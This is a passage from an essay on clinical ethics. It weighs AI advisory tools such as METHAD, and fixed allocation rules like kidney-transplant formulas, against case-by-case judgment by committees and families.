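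Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, judge decisions in clinical ethics by their accuracy and transparency. A decision is accurate if it best fits the relevant values and their weights in the case, and transparent if patients get an explanation of those values and how they were weighed. They think AI should improve on doctors and ethics committees in both respects.

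Commentators on METHAD see real potential for transparency. People often have strong moral intuitions without knowing what produced them. A committee that rejects METHAD's advice can see which weights it disagrees with, and has to explain why beneficence, for example, should count for more.

They are less hopeful about accuracy. A program that reads lung scans can outperform radiologists because it learns from later test results, but METHAD learns only from committees' verdicts and can at best match them. Pooling verdicts from many committees might beat any single committee, particularly when time is short. But the training cases were fairly easy, and the same trade-offs may not hold for a child who faces months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life.

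The definition of accuracy also assumes that the values in a case have correct weights. This assumption seems safe when a competent adult refuses a transfusion, but it didn't hold in any useful sense for LYFT. Everyone could see from the simulation who would gain and who would lose, and they still disagreed about whether that was fair. A better forecast would not have resolved the disagreement. If Chang is right that some options are on a par, no choice between them is the most accurate.

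Accuracy has a clearer meaning for predictions, such as the survival score's 69%. Its meaning is also clearer once a public body has adopted a rule, because anyone can then check whether officials followed it. Neither kind of accuracy shows that the rule is fair. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues acknowledge an ethical "grey zone" and suggest that a tool could show which weightings favour stopping treatment in such cases and which favour continuing. This proposal relies only on transparency, which is the more convincing half of their standard.

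### What goes wrong with rules

Formulas work badly for patients their designers didn't have in mind. Robinson describes people whose transplants failed because federal funding for their anti-rejection drugs ended after three years and they couldn't afford them. Suppose this happened to a 30-year-old woman without diabetes. The survival formula adds 0.398 to her score for the earlier transplant, whatever the reason it failed, whereas a committee could at least hear the reason. The penalty may be a sound prediction, but many people would say the system owes her something because it stopped paying for her drugs.

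A rule also spreads its designers' mistakes. For years, hospitals used an equation that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. This delayed diagnoses and referrals, and did far more damage than one biased doctor could have. Black Enterprise's *Restorative Justice Effort Addresses Long Delays In Kidney Transplants For Black Patients* (2026) points out that medical software contains many such equations and that doctors may not realise how often they affect care.

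However, because the error was uniform, hospitals could calculate its effect. From 2023, they had to review their records, and more than 21,000 Black candidates received credit for extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. The transplant rate for Black patients rose immediately by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, then levelled off, though the correction came too late for anyone who had died waiting. Nobody could have corrected thousands of separate, unrecorded hunches in this way.

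### Kidneys and chemotherapy

Kidney allocation suits a rule because kidneys are scarce. A doctor who pleads for one patient is also pleading against another, whom the doctor may never meet, and that other patient needs to know the same standard applied to both. The decision also recurs thousands of times a year, so analysts can simulate a rule beforehand and audit it afterwards. The transplant network exercises public authority over people who can't go elsewhere, which gives them a strong claim to see the rule and challenge it.

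Little of this applies to the woman with dementia and cancer. As far as anyone has said, she isn't competing with another patient for chemotherapy. Her wishes are unclear, and the way to clarify them is to talk to people who know her. If the treatment makes her last months frightening, that harm can't be undone. Irreversible harm alone isn't a reason to reject a simple rule, since a patient who misses out on a kidney may die. But deliberation can't spare both patients when there is only one kidney, whereas a long talk with the daughter might prevent the harm to this woman altogether.

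The same woman's care could call for both a fixed rule and individual judgment. If she and another patient needed the last intensive-care bed, the hospital should choose between them by a rule it had published before either of them arrived. But the people who know her should judge whether she would want the bed at all.
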